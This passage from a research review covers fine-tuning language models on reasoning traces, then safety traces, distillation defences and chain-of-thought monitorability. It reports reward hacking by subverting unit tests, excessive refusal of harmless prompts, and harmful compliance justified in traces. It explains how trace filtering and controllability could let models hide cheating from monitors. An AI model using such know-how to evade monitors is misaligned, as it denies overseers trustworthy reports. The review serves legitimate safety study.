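| Mathematics, with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same responses, traces removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown game, with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because their datasets have the same problems, worked summaries and answers. Adding the traces raised the score on competition mathematics by 49 points, a far larger gain than Griot and colleagues saw on their mostly easier questions. The traces also added about 15 points each in programming and science, which the data did not cover. But the model followed instructions slightly better without them.

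The Countdown row suggests that some of what a model learns from reasoning traces is a way of working. In this game, the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The traces contain a lot of trial and error but no advanced mathematics, yet training on them almost tripled the score on AIME.

The early dip seems to have happened because the model learned to imitate the form of long reasoning traces before it could use them effectively. Its responses became much longer at first, when scores were lowest, and then shortened as scores recovered. Early in training, the model often tried one unproductive approach after another. Later it checked its work more and reached correct answers in fewer tokens.

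Repeating examples helped the model get through this phase. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with a single pass through 20,000, using the same batch size and number of updates. The model scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond with the repeated small set and 46.8% with the larger one. Eight passes through all 20,000, with bigger batches, raised scores further. Too much training eventually hurt, and scores fell even in mathematics after 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

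A model also has to be capable enough to benefit, and size alone does not guarantee that. With the same data and training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and it kept writing very long responses. InternLM2.5 has 20 billion parameters but started out weaker than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Countdown traces raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

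When Ren and colleagues gave SFT and RL the same problems and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. The two runs used different amounts of computation, and a different reward might have changed the result. Still, the comparison shows that SFT does not always transfer poorly. The models trained on mathematical reasoning traces also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

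### Two teachers for the same problems

Low perplexity was the best predictor of gains in Harada and colleagues' comparison of datasets, but those datasets had different prompts. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, kept the problems fixed and found the opposite. They had two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, solve about 500,000 hard mathematics problems. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned four students on each teacher's traces. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

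| Student | DeepSeek-R1-0528 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

All four students scored higher when trained on the gpt-oss traces than on DeepSeek's, yet they fitted the gpt-oss traces less well. Training loss settled at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces and between 0.2 and 0.3 on DeepSeek's. Neither training for longer nor allowing the students to reason at greater length closed the gap in scores.

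The average loss is misleading here because most tokens in a trace are easy to predict. After training on DeepSeek's traces, the Qwen3 student had a loss below 0.1 on about three quarters of the tokens. The difficult tokens were mostly words that begin a new step, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in DeepSeek's traces or "Thus" and "Check" in those from gpt-oss. For example, if these words have a loss of 1.6 and all other tokens have a loss of zero, the average loss is 0.24 in a dataset where they make up 15% of the tokens and 0.56 in one where they make up 35%, even though they are equally hard to predict in both.

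Griot and colleagues also found that training loss did not reliably predict accuracy. It ranked their full and shortened traces correctly for one teacher but not for the other. When they cut traces off partway through, the loss fell, but accuracy usually fell too.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to how the teachers reason. DeepSeek-R1 often jumps to a new idea before following up the last one, while gpt-oss tends to pursue a single line of deduction. The students copied these habits, and those trained on DeepSeek's traces often got lost in side branches. When the researchers removed the traces that branched most often, the average score of students trained on DeepSeek's data rose by 3.6%, although they had fewer examples.

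That experiment makes the explanation fairly convincing, but the study covers only two teachers and tests only mathematics. The choice of teacher may matter less in other settings. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their Qwen teacher with DeepSeek-R1.

### Losses in very small models

Training a small model on a small number of reasoning traces can make it much worse. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 traces, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost about three-quarters of its original accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 50% to 45%.

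The larger models soon recovered. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% with 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter version was only slightly above its starting score after 32,000. The smallest models never recovered, even with 220,000 traces. Gemma 3 fell from 24% to 15%, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 14% to 11%.

The models quickly learned to sound reflective. After training on 8,000 traces, a Qwen model reconsidered its work in about 75% of responses, up from under 5%. In the two models where the researchers compared lengths, such responses were around 2,000 tokens longer than others. More steps give more chances to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a 20-step solution will be right 82% of the time and a 120-step solution 30% of the time.

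Luo and colleagues tested the models on long sums that needed only simple arithmetic, to separate this effect from the difficulty of the mathematics. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30% and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The model often wrote "wait" and restated an equation, then made the same kind of mistake again.

Luo and colleagues attribute the recovery to larger datasets, but the amount of training may matter as much as the amount of data. Larger datasets probably also meant more updates, and Ren and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery with a fixed set of examples. Part of the initial loss may also come from imitating another model's style, which can harm models that have already been through post-training. Whatever the cause, a developer with a very small model and a few thousand traces should compare the fine-tuned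 model with the original before using it. Poor performance after SFT can carry over into RL, though Luo and colleagues found that enough trace data improved RL results even for models that SFT had made worse.

### Whether the reasoning has to be valid

A reasoning trace can reach a correct answer through an invalid step. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64, for example, gives the correct answer of 1/4, but cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. A program that checks only final answers would accept this trace, and fine-tuning on it would train the student model to reproduce the false step.

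Training on damaged traces sometimes seems to do little harm. Li and colleagues deleted random steps from each trace but kept the correct answer. Students trained on DeepSeek's damaged traces lost very little and even improved on some benchmarks, but students trained on the damaged gpt-oss traces became much worse. Many steps in DeepSeek's traces were probably side branches that the solution did not need, whereas each step in a tight deduction depends on the ones before it.

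Griot and colleagues also damaged traces by keeping only the beginning of each one, cut to the length of the shorter of the two rewritten versions, and adding the correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B and the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LoRA, this worked substantially worse than the rewritten trace. The two largest students did about as well with either, perhaps because they could fill in the missing reasoning.

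The human-written solutions in Ren and colleagues' comparison were often short or missing steps, and training on them lowered the Qwen model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. They also differed in style from the model-written solutions, so the missing steps may not fully explain the drop.

A trace can therefore help even if it contains dead ends, gaps and perhaps even a wrong answer, as long as the student can still learn a useful way of working from it. None of these experiments changes only validity, because deleting or cutting steps also shortens the trace. They also don't justify accepting false reasoning on purpose, especially if people will later rely on the student's explanations.

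### Fine-tuning a reasoning model without traces

Companies often want to fine-tune a reasoning model on data that has no traces, such as records of what a person or another model did. In the earlier experiments on responses from other models, reasoning models trained only on answers were still good at mathematics once they could reason again, although one might expect such training to stop a model from reasoning.

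Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, applied this to agents. They trained students on a teacher's actions and left the reasoning block empty. To keep the students from changing too much, they added a loss penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on text that model had generated. When they turned reasoning back on, the students still reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score rose from 7% to 18%, and the 32-billion-parameter version's rose from 12% to 25%.

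Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block raised the smaller model's score further, to 35%. The student learned something from the actions alone, but much of what it could learn was in the reasons for them. The penalty probably did much to preserve the students' reasoning, so a company that fine-tunes on bare answers with the ordinary loss may not get the same result.

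### Exact traces and summaries

Developers of the strongest closed models usually show users a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the exact trace. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gave experimental support for this policy. A teacher model at the level of GPT-6 Astra did programming tasks and defensive security work. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on the results, one with summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other with the exact traces. Both then received light RL. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the students' percentage scores on two tests of cyber ability when they were allowed the most reasoning.

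| Test | Summaries, before RL | Exact traces, before RL | Summaries, after RL | Exact traces, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Exact traces were clearly better training data in this setting. RL reduced their lead on SEC-bench Pro but increased it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. Although the training tasks were defensive, the traces also taught skills that an attacker could use.

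The result reversed when the students had a smaller token budget. With about 16,000 tokens after RL, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the other scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes, as some of Griot and colleagues' students did.

OpenAI concludes that hiding exact traces limits how much of a model's ability others can copy. It worries that a copy may have the teacher's skills without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, raises the same concern and calls traces a prime target. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in hiding traces, since they can help a rival's model, and its usage policy forbids using its outputs to build competing models. The experiment used one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans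 to try others.

Hiding the trace can slow copying but does not prevent it. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, together with the summaries that OpenAI provides. On AppWorld, Qwen3's score rose from 7% to 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, it rose from 3% to 28%. The researchers did not have the exact traces, so they could not measure how much more those would have added.

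The policy also harms legitimate users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong. Because of the policy, curators who want exact traces have to get them from models whose developers publish the reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and gpt-oss, even when a stronger closed model exists.

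## Reasoning traces about safety rules

Harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, and mathematics data weakens them more when it includes reasoning traces. Ren and colleagues showed this by giving harmful requests to three base models before and after training them on mathematics data, with and without the traces. All three models complied with substantially more of the requests after training with traces, and the increase was much smaller after training without them.

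The base models often gave short refusals. After training on traces, a model typically started with a warning, justified the request in its trace (for example, as "for educational purposes") and then gave harmful details surrounded by caveats. An automated search found such justifications in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. Across checkpoints from the run with traces, this share had a correlation of 0.979 with harmful compliance.

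Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that when a request is harmful, the obstacle is the refusal. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The models compared also differ in more than their training data, because only the one trained on traces reasons before it answers.

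*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of safety in models with 32 billion parameters. Qwen's instruction-tuned model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 test requests. The rate was 60.4% for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. It was 29.5% for LIMO and 50.7% for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model. Some of the test requests are minor, such as the paper's own example of a harmful question, which asks what "the f word" is in Spanish.

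Reasoning models can be at least as safe as other models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and ranked three reasoning models as the safest, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Developers can restore refusals by adding reasoning traces that deal with harmful requests.

### Deliberative alignment

The best-known way to write such traces comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes the safety training of o1 and related models:

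1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the part of the safety policy that covers a given request into the system prompt, and have the model write a trace and an answer.
3. Have a judge model that can see the policy score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on what remains.
5. Continue with RL, using the same judge to provide the reward.

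The fourth step is what makes the model learn the rules. Let *s* be the policy, *x* the request, *c* the trace and *a* the answer, with *n* tokens in the trace and answer together. The model that writes the data has the policy in its input, but the model in training does not:

$$(c, a) \sim p_{\text{writer}}(\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{n}\log p_\theta(c, a \mid x)$$

The traces refer to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model can predict the traces well only if its weights encode the rules. In earlier methods, developers used the rules only to decide which responses were good, and the model had to infer the rules from examples.

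OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. The user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot find the owner. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, recognizes it as a request for help evading the law, notes that the encoding is a trick and concludes that its policy requires a refusal.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better at avoiding harmful outputs and more willing to answer harmless prompts than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. Those models differed from o1 in much more than their safety data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. OpenAI nevertheless kept the method and built GPT-5's safe-completion training on it.

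OpenAI's model wrote its own training data, but many later projects took the traces from a stronger model, which works less predictably. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on traces from seven teacher models. Larger teachers responded more safely to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Training on traces from weak teachers also did lasting damage to students' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its score on mathematics and general knowledge when its traces came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

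### Beam's safety data

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version of the recipe. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, released in November 2026. Reflection trained one copy of the pretrained model for ability and another for safety and alignment, then used on-policy distillation to merge what the two copies had learned.

The developers built the SFT safety data in repeated rounds. In each round, they trained a model, searched for prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or decline harmless ones, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. The final set covers direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look harmful.

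A model with the policy in its system prompt wrote several traces and answers for each prompt. A judge discarded any that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A separate model then rewrote the remaining traces to read as general deliberation about safety principles rather than reciting a document. Finally, the developers removed the policy from the prompt.

In the original method, a trace can cite a policy that appears nowhere in the conversation. The rewriting step addresses this and may also make the reasoning easier to apply to cases that no rule mentions. Reflection's account of the safety training does not compare rewritten traces with the originals, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

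In multi-turn conversations, the loss covers only the last reply, so earlier replies can contain harmful material. This extends Qi and colleagues' recovery examples to whole conversations.

Safety examples make up 1.6% of the SFT data for the safety and alignment copy. This share is hard to compare with those in other recipes because it excludes all the data used to train the other copy. It also excludes the RL stage, where safety tasks had a weight of 5% and harmful tasks outnumbered harmless ones by five to one.

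During RL, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, and the answer rate on harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then reversed much of both changes, lowering the refusal rate by 4.4% and raising the answer rate by 9.9%. In Reflection's own tests, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. If the relative changes compound, the SFT model already refused or redirected about 86% of harmful requests and answered about 83% of harmless ones. SFT therefore accounted for most of the final behaviour, including the refusal of nearly one in five harmless requests.

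The same data can also affect models of different sizes differently. In an earlier iteration, Reflection used identical data and settings for safety copies with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger one's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower, but its score on harmful requests was also 3.1% lower. Lu and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for over-refusal in two far smaller Qwen models, where the larger one over-refused more. A recipe tuned on a small model may therefore need adjusting for a large one.

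### SafeChain, STAR-1 and the safety tax

Curators without a pipeline like Reflection's can use public datasets of safety traces. SafeChain, from 2025, has 40,000 examples with long traces. STAR-1 has only 1,000 because Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) filtered their data heavily. They started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and had 41,000 after removing duplicates. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each instruction, with the policy for that instruction's category in the prompt.

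GPT-4o then scored every example out of ten for safety, for using only the relevant rules and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from the most common categories and sources.

The table compares the two datasets on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. The first two result columns come from Wang and colleagues. The last two come from *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used fewer safety tests but also measured over-refusal, averaged over three sets of harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

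| Safety data | Unsafe responses (Wang) | Reasoning accuracy (Wang) | Unsafe responses (Sun) | Harmless prompts declined (Sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 60.4 | 48.3 | 4.7 |
| SafeChain | 29.4 | 59.7 | 40.7 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 6.7 | 57.4 | 5.7 | 35.0 |

Fine-tuning on SafeChain had almost no side effects but left the model unsafe. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 made it much safer, but it then refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Two other public datasets led to even more over-refusal in Sun and colleagues' tests, at 49% for R1-Act and 65% for RealSafe-R1.

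The number of examples explains little of the difference. A random 1,000 of SafeChain's 40,000 examples made this model almost as safe as the full set did, with 32.9% of its responses unsafe. Filtering mattered more, since the unsafe rate was 16.1% with 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had given middling scores and 6.7% with the best 1,000.

To reduce over-refusal, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's harmful requests as similar harmless ones and added 915 of these, with helpful answers, to the training data. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

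Huang and colleagues named the loss of reasoning ability from safety training the "safety tax". They trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests from SafeChain, and separately on 1,000 refusals that all had the same short trace. SafeChain lowered the rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8%, and average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 63.4% to 56.3%. The refusals lowered the rate of harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%. When another model, LIMO, was trained on SafeChain, it lost eight points on GPQA Diamond and its rate of harmful answers stayed at about 30%.

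Wang and colleagues had found a much smaller safety tax. Across five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training on STAR-1 changed reasoning accuracy by between −3.0 and +1.3 points. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a far worse result when they trained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 on the same data. They also had s1.1 rewrite each trace and answer in its own words, then trained another copy of the model on the rewritten data.

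| Safety data | Unsafe responses | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless XSTest prompts declined | Unsafe responses, reworded data | Reasoning accuracy, reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 57.8 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Fixed refusals | 0.5 | 18.5 | 50.2 | 3.7 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 1.6 | 40.7 | 50.8 | 1.9 | 44.1 |
| R1-Act | 1.6 | 21.1 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 42.3 |

Rewording recovered most of the lost accuracy for the fixed refusals and more than half for R1-Act, but only 3.4 points for STAR-1. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model loses less when it trains on its own wording.

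Training settings probably explain much of the gap between the two results for STAR-1. Xie and colleagues used five times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues did and capped responses at 5,000 tokens, which penalises a model that reasons at length. When they trained only a small adapter on the reworded refusals, unsafe responses fell to 1.3% and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's. The matching run with the original refusals makes a poor comparison because its scores on three safety tests were identical to the untrained model's, so the training may have had no effect. Still, a model can evidently learn to refuse without losing reasoning accuracy. A developer who sees a large drop in accuracy should try a lower learning rate or an adapter before looking for different data.

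Very few examples can teach a model to refuse. Fine-tuning on ten examples from STAR-1 cut s1.1's unsafe responses from 61.7% to 1.8%, but the model then refused 69.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The number needed varies. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, 100 examples built from STAR-1's prompts barely changed the safety of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

### Whether the reasons matter

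The argument for teaching a model the reasons for refusing is that it can then handle requests unlike any in its training data, such as o1's coded message. Wang and colleagues tested part of this argument by removing the traces from STAR-1 and keeping the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over four tests.

| Model | Before training | With traces | Without traces |
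|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5B | 64.2 | 9.7 | 45.9 |
| Reasoning model, 7B | 54.6 | 6.7 | 20.8 |
| Reasoning model, 8B | 44.3 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Ordinary model, 1.5B | 18.4 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary model, 7B | 19.3 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary model, 8B | 15.0 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Traces helped all three reasoning models, and for the two larger ones they helped most on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. But ordinary instruction-tuned models trained on traces were slightly less safe than those trained on bare refusals. If the reasons themselves improved safety, they should have helped both kinds of model. Perhaps reasoning models need safety examples in the format they use, because otherwise they keep reasoning about harmful requests as they did before.

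Xie and colleagues' results with fixed refusals suggest the same conclusion. Their traces contain no reasons, only a stock statement that the model should not answer. Yet training on them led to slightly fewer unsafe responses than training on STAR-1's discussions of policy, and almost exactly as much over-refusal.

There is also a theoretical objection, that a model may learn to write approved reasoning without relying on it. The probability in the loss splits into two factors:

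$$p_\theta(c, a \mid x) = p_\theta(c \mid x)\; p_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

The second factor allows the answer to depend on the trace but does not require it to. The judge has removed every example in which the trace and the answer disagree, so the SFT data contains no examples in which ignoring the trace would lead to a mistake. A model that decides from the request alone can fit this data just as well.

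In practice, models can give safe answers after poor reasoning. After training on STAR-1, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 93.5% of the requests in a benchmark that also grades reasoning, but its traces scored 45.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar gap, with 99.0% for answers and 48.9% for traces. Sun and colleagues narrowed the gap with RL that rewards agreement between traces and answers. Without that reward, their model's combined score on the benchmark fell from 78.0 to 47.9. A safe answer after poor reasoning does not harm the user, but it suggests that the answer did not come from the trace, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

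Pathmanathan and Huang found the opposite combination, in which student models sometimes reasoned like their teacher and then gave a harmful answer. In many of these cases, more than half of eight new responses to the same request were safe. The unsafe responses were also closer than the safe ones to the original model in token probabilities and internal activity. When the researchers chose the response whose internal activity was furthest from the original model's, harmful compliance fell by 28% to 35%, but general ability fell by 8% to 11%.

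The paper concludes that the students keep unsafe behaviour from before training. That is plausible, but the original model would not have written a refusal with policy reasoning, so safe responses would look less like its output even if this conclusion were wrong.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from outside SFT. Zhao and colleagues combined traces with documents about the likely consequences of a request during mid-training, and most of the benefit remained after later training without safety data. They describe two other projects from 2026 that extend the idea, one using synthetic documents about aligned behaviour and the other using documents derived from a developer's specification of how its model should behave. Such documents can explain a value without tying it to a particular refusal. Kim and Kim also found that specific reasons reduced over-refusal in their experiments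 with ordinary refusals.

There is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning on safety traces improves refusals in reasoning models, but only weak evidence that the reasons given in the traces cause the improvement. Curators can at least make the reasoning harder for a model to ignore by including harmless prompts, assessing them in the same form as harmful ones, and ending those traces with a helpful answer. R1-Act does this, and s1.1 declined 18.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on the full set. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on only ten R1-Act examples, all with harmful prompts, it declined 56.2%.

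## Training on reasoning traces and the ability to monitor models

Several developers now monitor their models by reading the reasoning traces, usually with a second model as the monitor. In 2025, OpenAI tried this on an agent that had to complete partly written code until every unit test passed. The agent sometimes subverted the tests instead of finishing the code, which is a form of reward hacking (getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task). The monitor read the agent's trace, actions and final output, and was very good at flagging these attempts.

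Such a monitor depends on monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour, here by reading its trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading labs, calls it a fragile opportunity and urges developers to consider how their training choices, which include fine-tuning on reasoning traces, affect it.

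### Three pressures on a trace

SFT shapes reasoning traces most directly, because the model learns to imitate the traces chosen for training, including their language, their length and the kinds of things they leave out.

RL can also shape a trace, depending on what the grader sees. The grader is the program or model that scores each attempt. For a request *x*, a trace *c*, an answer *a* and a reward *R*, the basic form of RL changes the weights in the direction

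$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(c \mid x) + R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid x, c)\big]$$

The first term changes the trace even if the grader sees only the answer, but in that case a trace becomes more likely only if it leads to better answers. If the grader also reads the trace, a trace can become more likely because the grader scores the trace itself highly. A model that cheats and admits it in its trace can then raise its reward if it stops cheating or if it stops admitting it, and the second may be easier to learn.

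The remaining pressure, called spillover, can occur even when the trace isn't rewarded. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model trained to write careful, inoffensive answers may start to write its traces the same way. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, notes that experimenters have observed this and that it could matter more than small amounts of direct grading of traces.

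In SFT, a model imitates habits in the demonstrations, though it may extend them to new situations. In RL, it makes its own attempts, so it can learn to omit information from its reasoning in ways that no demonstration showed. A result about one kind of training is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

### How a filter can teach silence

Curators routinely drop traces they don't like. Suppose a teacher model solves 1,000 programming tasks and cheats on 100 of them. Its traces mention the cheating in 80 of those cases but not in the other 20. The curator can't easily recognise cheating in the code, so they remove every trace that mentions it.

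| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 900 | 900 |
| Cheating that the trace mentions | 80 | 0 |
| Cheating that the trace leaves out | 20 | 20 |
| Share of solutions that cheat | 10% | 2.2% |
| Share of cheating that goes unmentioned | 20% | 100% |

The filter made cheating much rarer, as the curator intended. But in each remaining case, the teacher cheats without mentioning it in the trace. A student trained on this data would probably cheat less often than the teacher, but a monitor that read its traces would have a harder time detecting when it cheated.

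Filtering on the action avoids this. If a check of the code caught half of the cheating regardless of what the traces contained, 40 open cases and 10 silent ones would remain, so the silent share would still be 20%. Editing the traces is worse than either filter, because deleting the incriminating sentences and keeping the solutions would make all 100 cases silent.

A filter for correct answers can also have this effect, even if nobody looks at the traces. When a teacher model guesses the right answer and then writes a derivation to fit it, the filter keeps the example, and the student model learns to present guesses as derivations.

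The argument is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes an informed guess from one contributor, who thinks Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, mainly because of spillover. The contributor also finds it plausible that Anthropic's early training data contains examples in which a model has clearly reasoned about something without mentioning it, and that the habit spreads from those examples.

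In a related comment on Redwood's other review, a reader says that SFT on traces from a perfectly monitorable teacher might still teach the student that traces should look nice, even if RL would otherwise have led it to write down its misaligned thoughts. The reader doubts this matters much if SFT comes before RL, because a model that never imitated traces might write them in the style of its ordinary answers, which would hardly be more revealing.

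### What developers do with traces

The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have published the most detail. Nearly all of them start with SFT on long reasoning traces, and many don't make clear whether the reward models they used later in training had access to the traces.

| Model | Traces used for SFT | Pressure on traces in RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Selected for readability; later round excluded mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code | Reward for keeping to one language; the reward model for harmlessness read the traces |
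| Qwen3 | Excluded guesswork, incomprehensible text and traces that did not match their answers | Not specified |
| MiniMax-M1 | Long traces, with few details | A reward model scored the traces, and the model learned to exploit its preference for length |
| Kimi K2 | Helpful, honest and harmless examples | Strong penalty on length |

Most of these filters concern readability and look harmless. Qwen3's rule against guesswork is less clearly harmless, because it removes traces with explicit guessing but can let through a guess written up as a derivation. The rule against traces that contradict their answers is easier to defend, since an observer learns little from a trace that supports one answer when the model gives another.

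In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it does not train against monitors that read traces or internal activity, with two exceptions. In SFT, some data came from transcripts of earlier models and went through filters that could read the traces. In RL, a technical error gave the reward code access to traces in some environments.

The same report describes how pressure on traces can pass from one generation of models to the next. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their traces. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive that it knows of. A developer that stops penalising traces can therefore still pass on the effects of earlier penalties through its SFT data.

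OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models, and it repeated the commitment in March 2026. In practice, this mainly restricts RL, where graders are not supposed to see the traces. Deliberative alignment depends on SFT on selected traces, which is also direct pressure in the ordinary sense. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI also sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier models, which could pass on traces that are hard to monitor.

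Evidence from Google's models suggests that SFT may deserve more attention than RL. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Gemini's usual SFT and no further training. They compared these models with the released ones on moral dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals, reward hacking and 50,000 user prompts. The results were very similar, which the researchers had not expected, and they warn against assuming the same is true of other model families or later versions of Gemini. The comparison did not cover monitorability, but if SFT determines most other safety properties of these models, the reasoning traces in the SFT data could well affect monitorability too.

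Outsiders find it hard to compare the three companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour and how much the traces help monitors detect it. Its audit found that none of the three publishes all four. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* had also recommended making standard, published evaluations an industry norm.

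### Fine-tuning makes traces easier to control

Researchers have measured the effect of SFT most clearly on chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning trace. A model with good control might be able to leave incriminating thoughts out of its trace or add innocent explanations.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of traces that comply. Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone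 was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

In April, Nishimura-Gasparian tested how easily fine-tuning could change this. The experiment used four open reasoning models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Qwen3. Each model first solved a set of tasks with no instruction about its trace. Nishimura-Gasparian then added an instruction to each prompt and edited the trace to comply with it, for example by changing the language or removing commas. After training on these examples, the models were tested on part of CoT-Control, whose instructions are mostly of different kinds from those in the training data.

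After training on 240 examples, average controllability on that test rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The gpt-oss models improved more than the Qwen models. The instruction to write in capitals was very similar in training and test, but leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. So the models had learned something more general than the specific instructions in the training data, although the training and test instructions still had similar structures.

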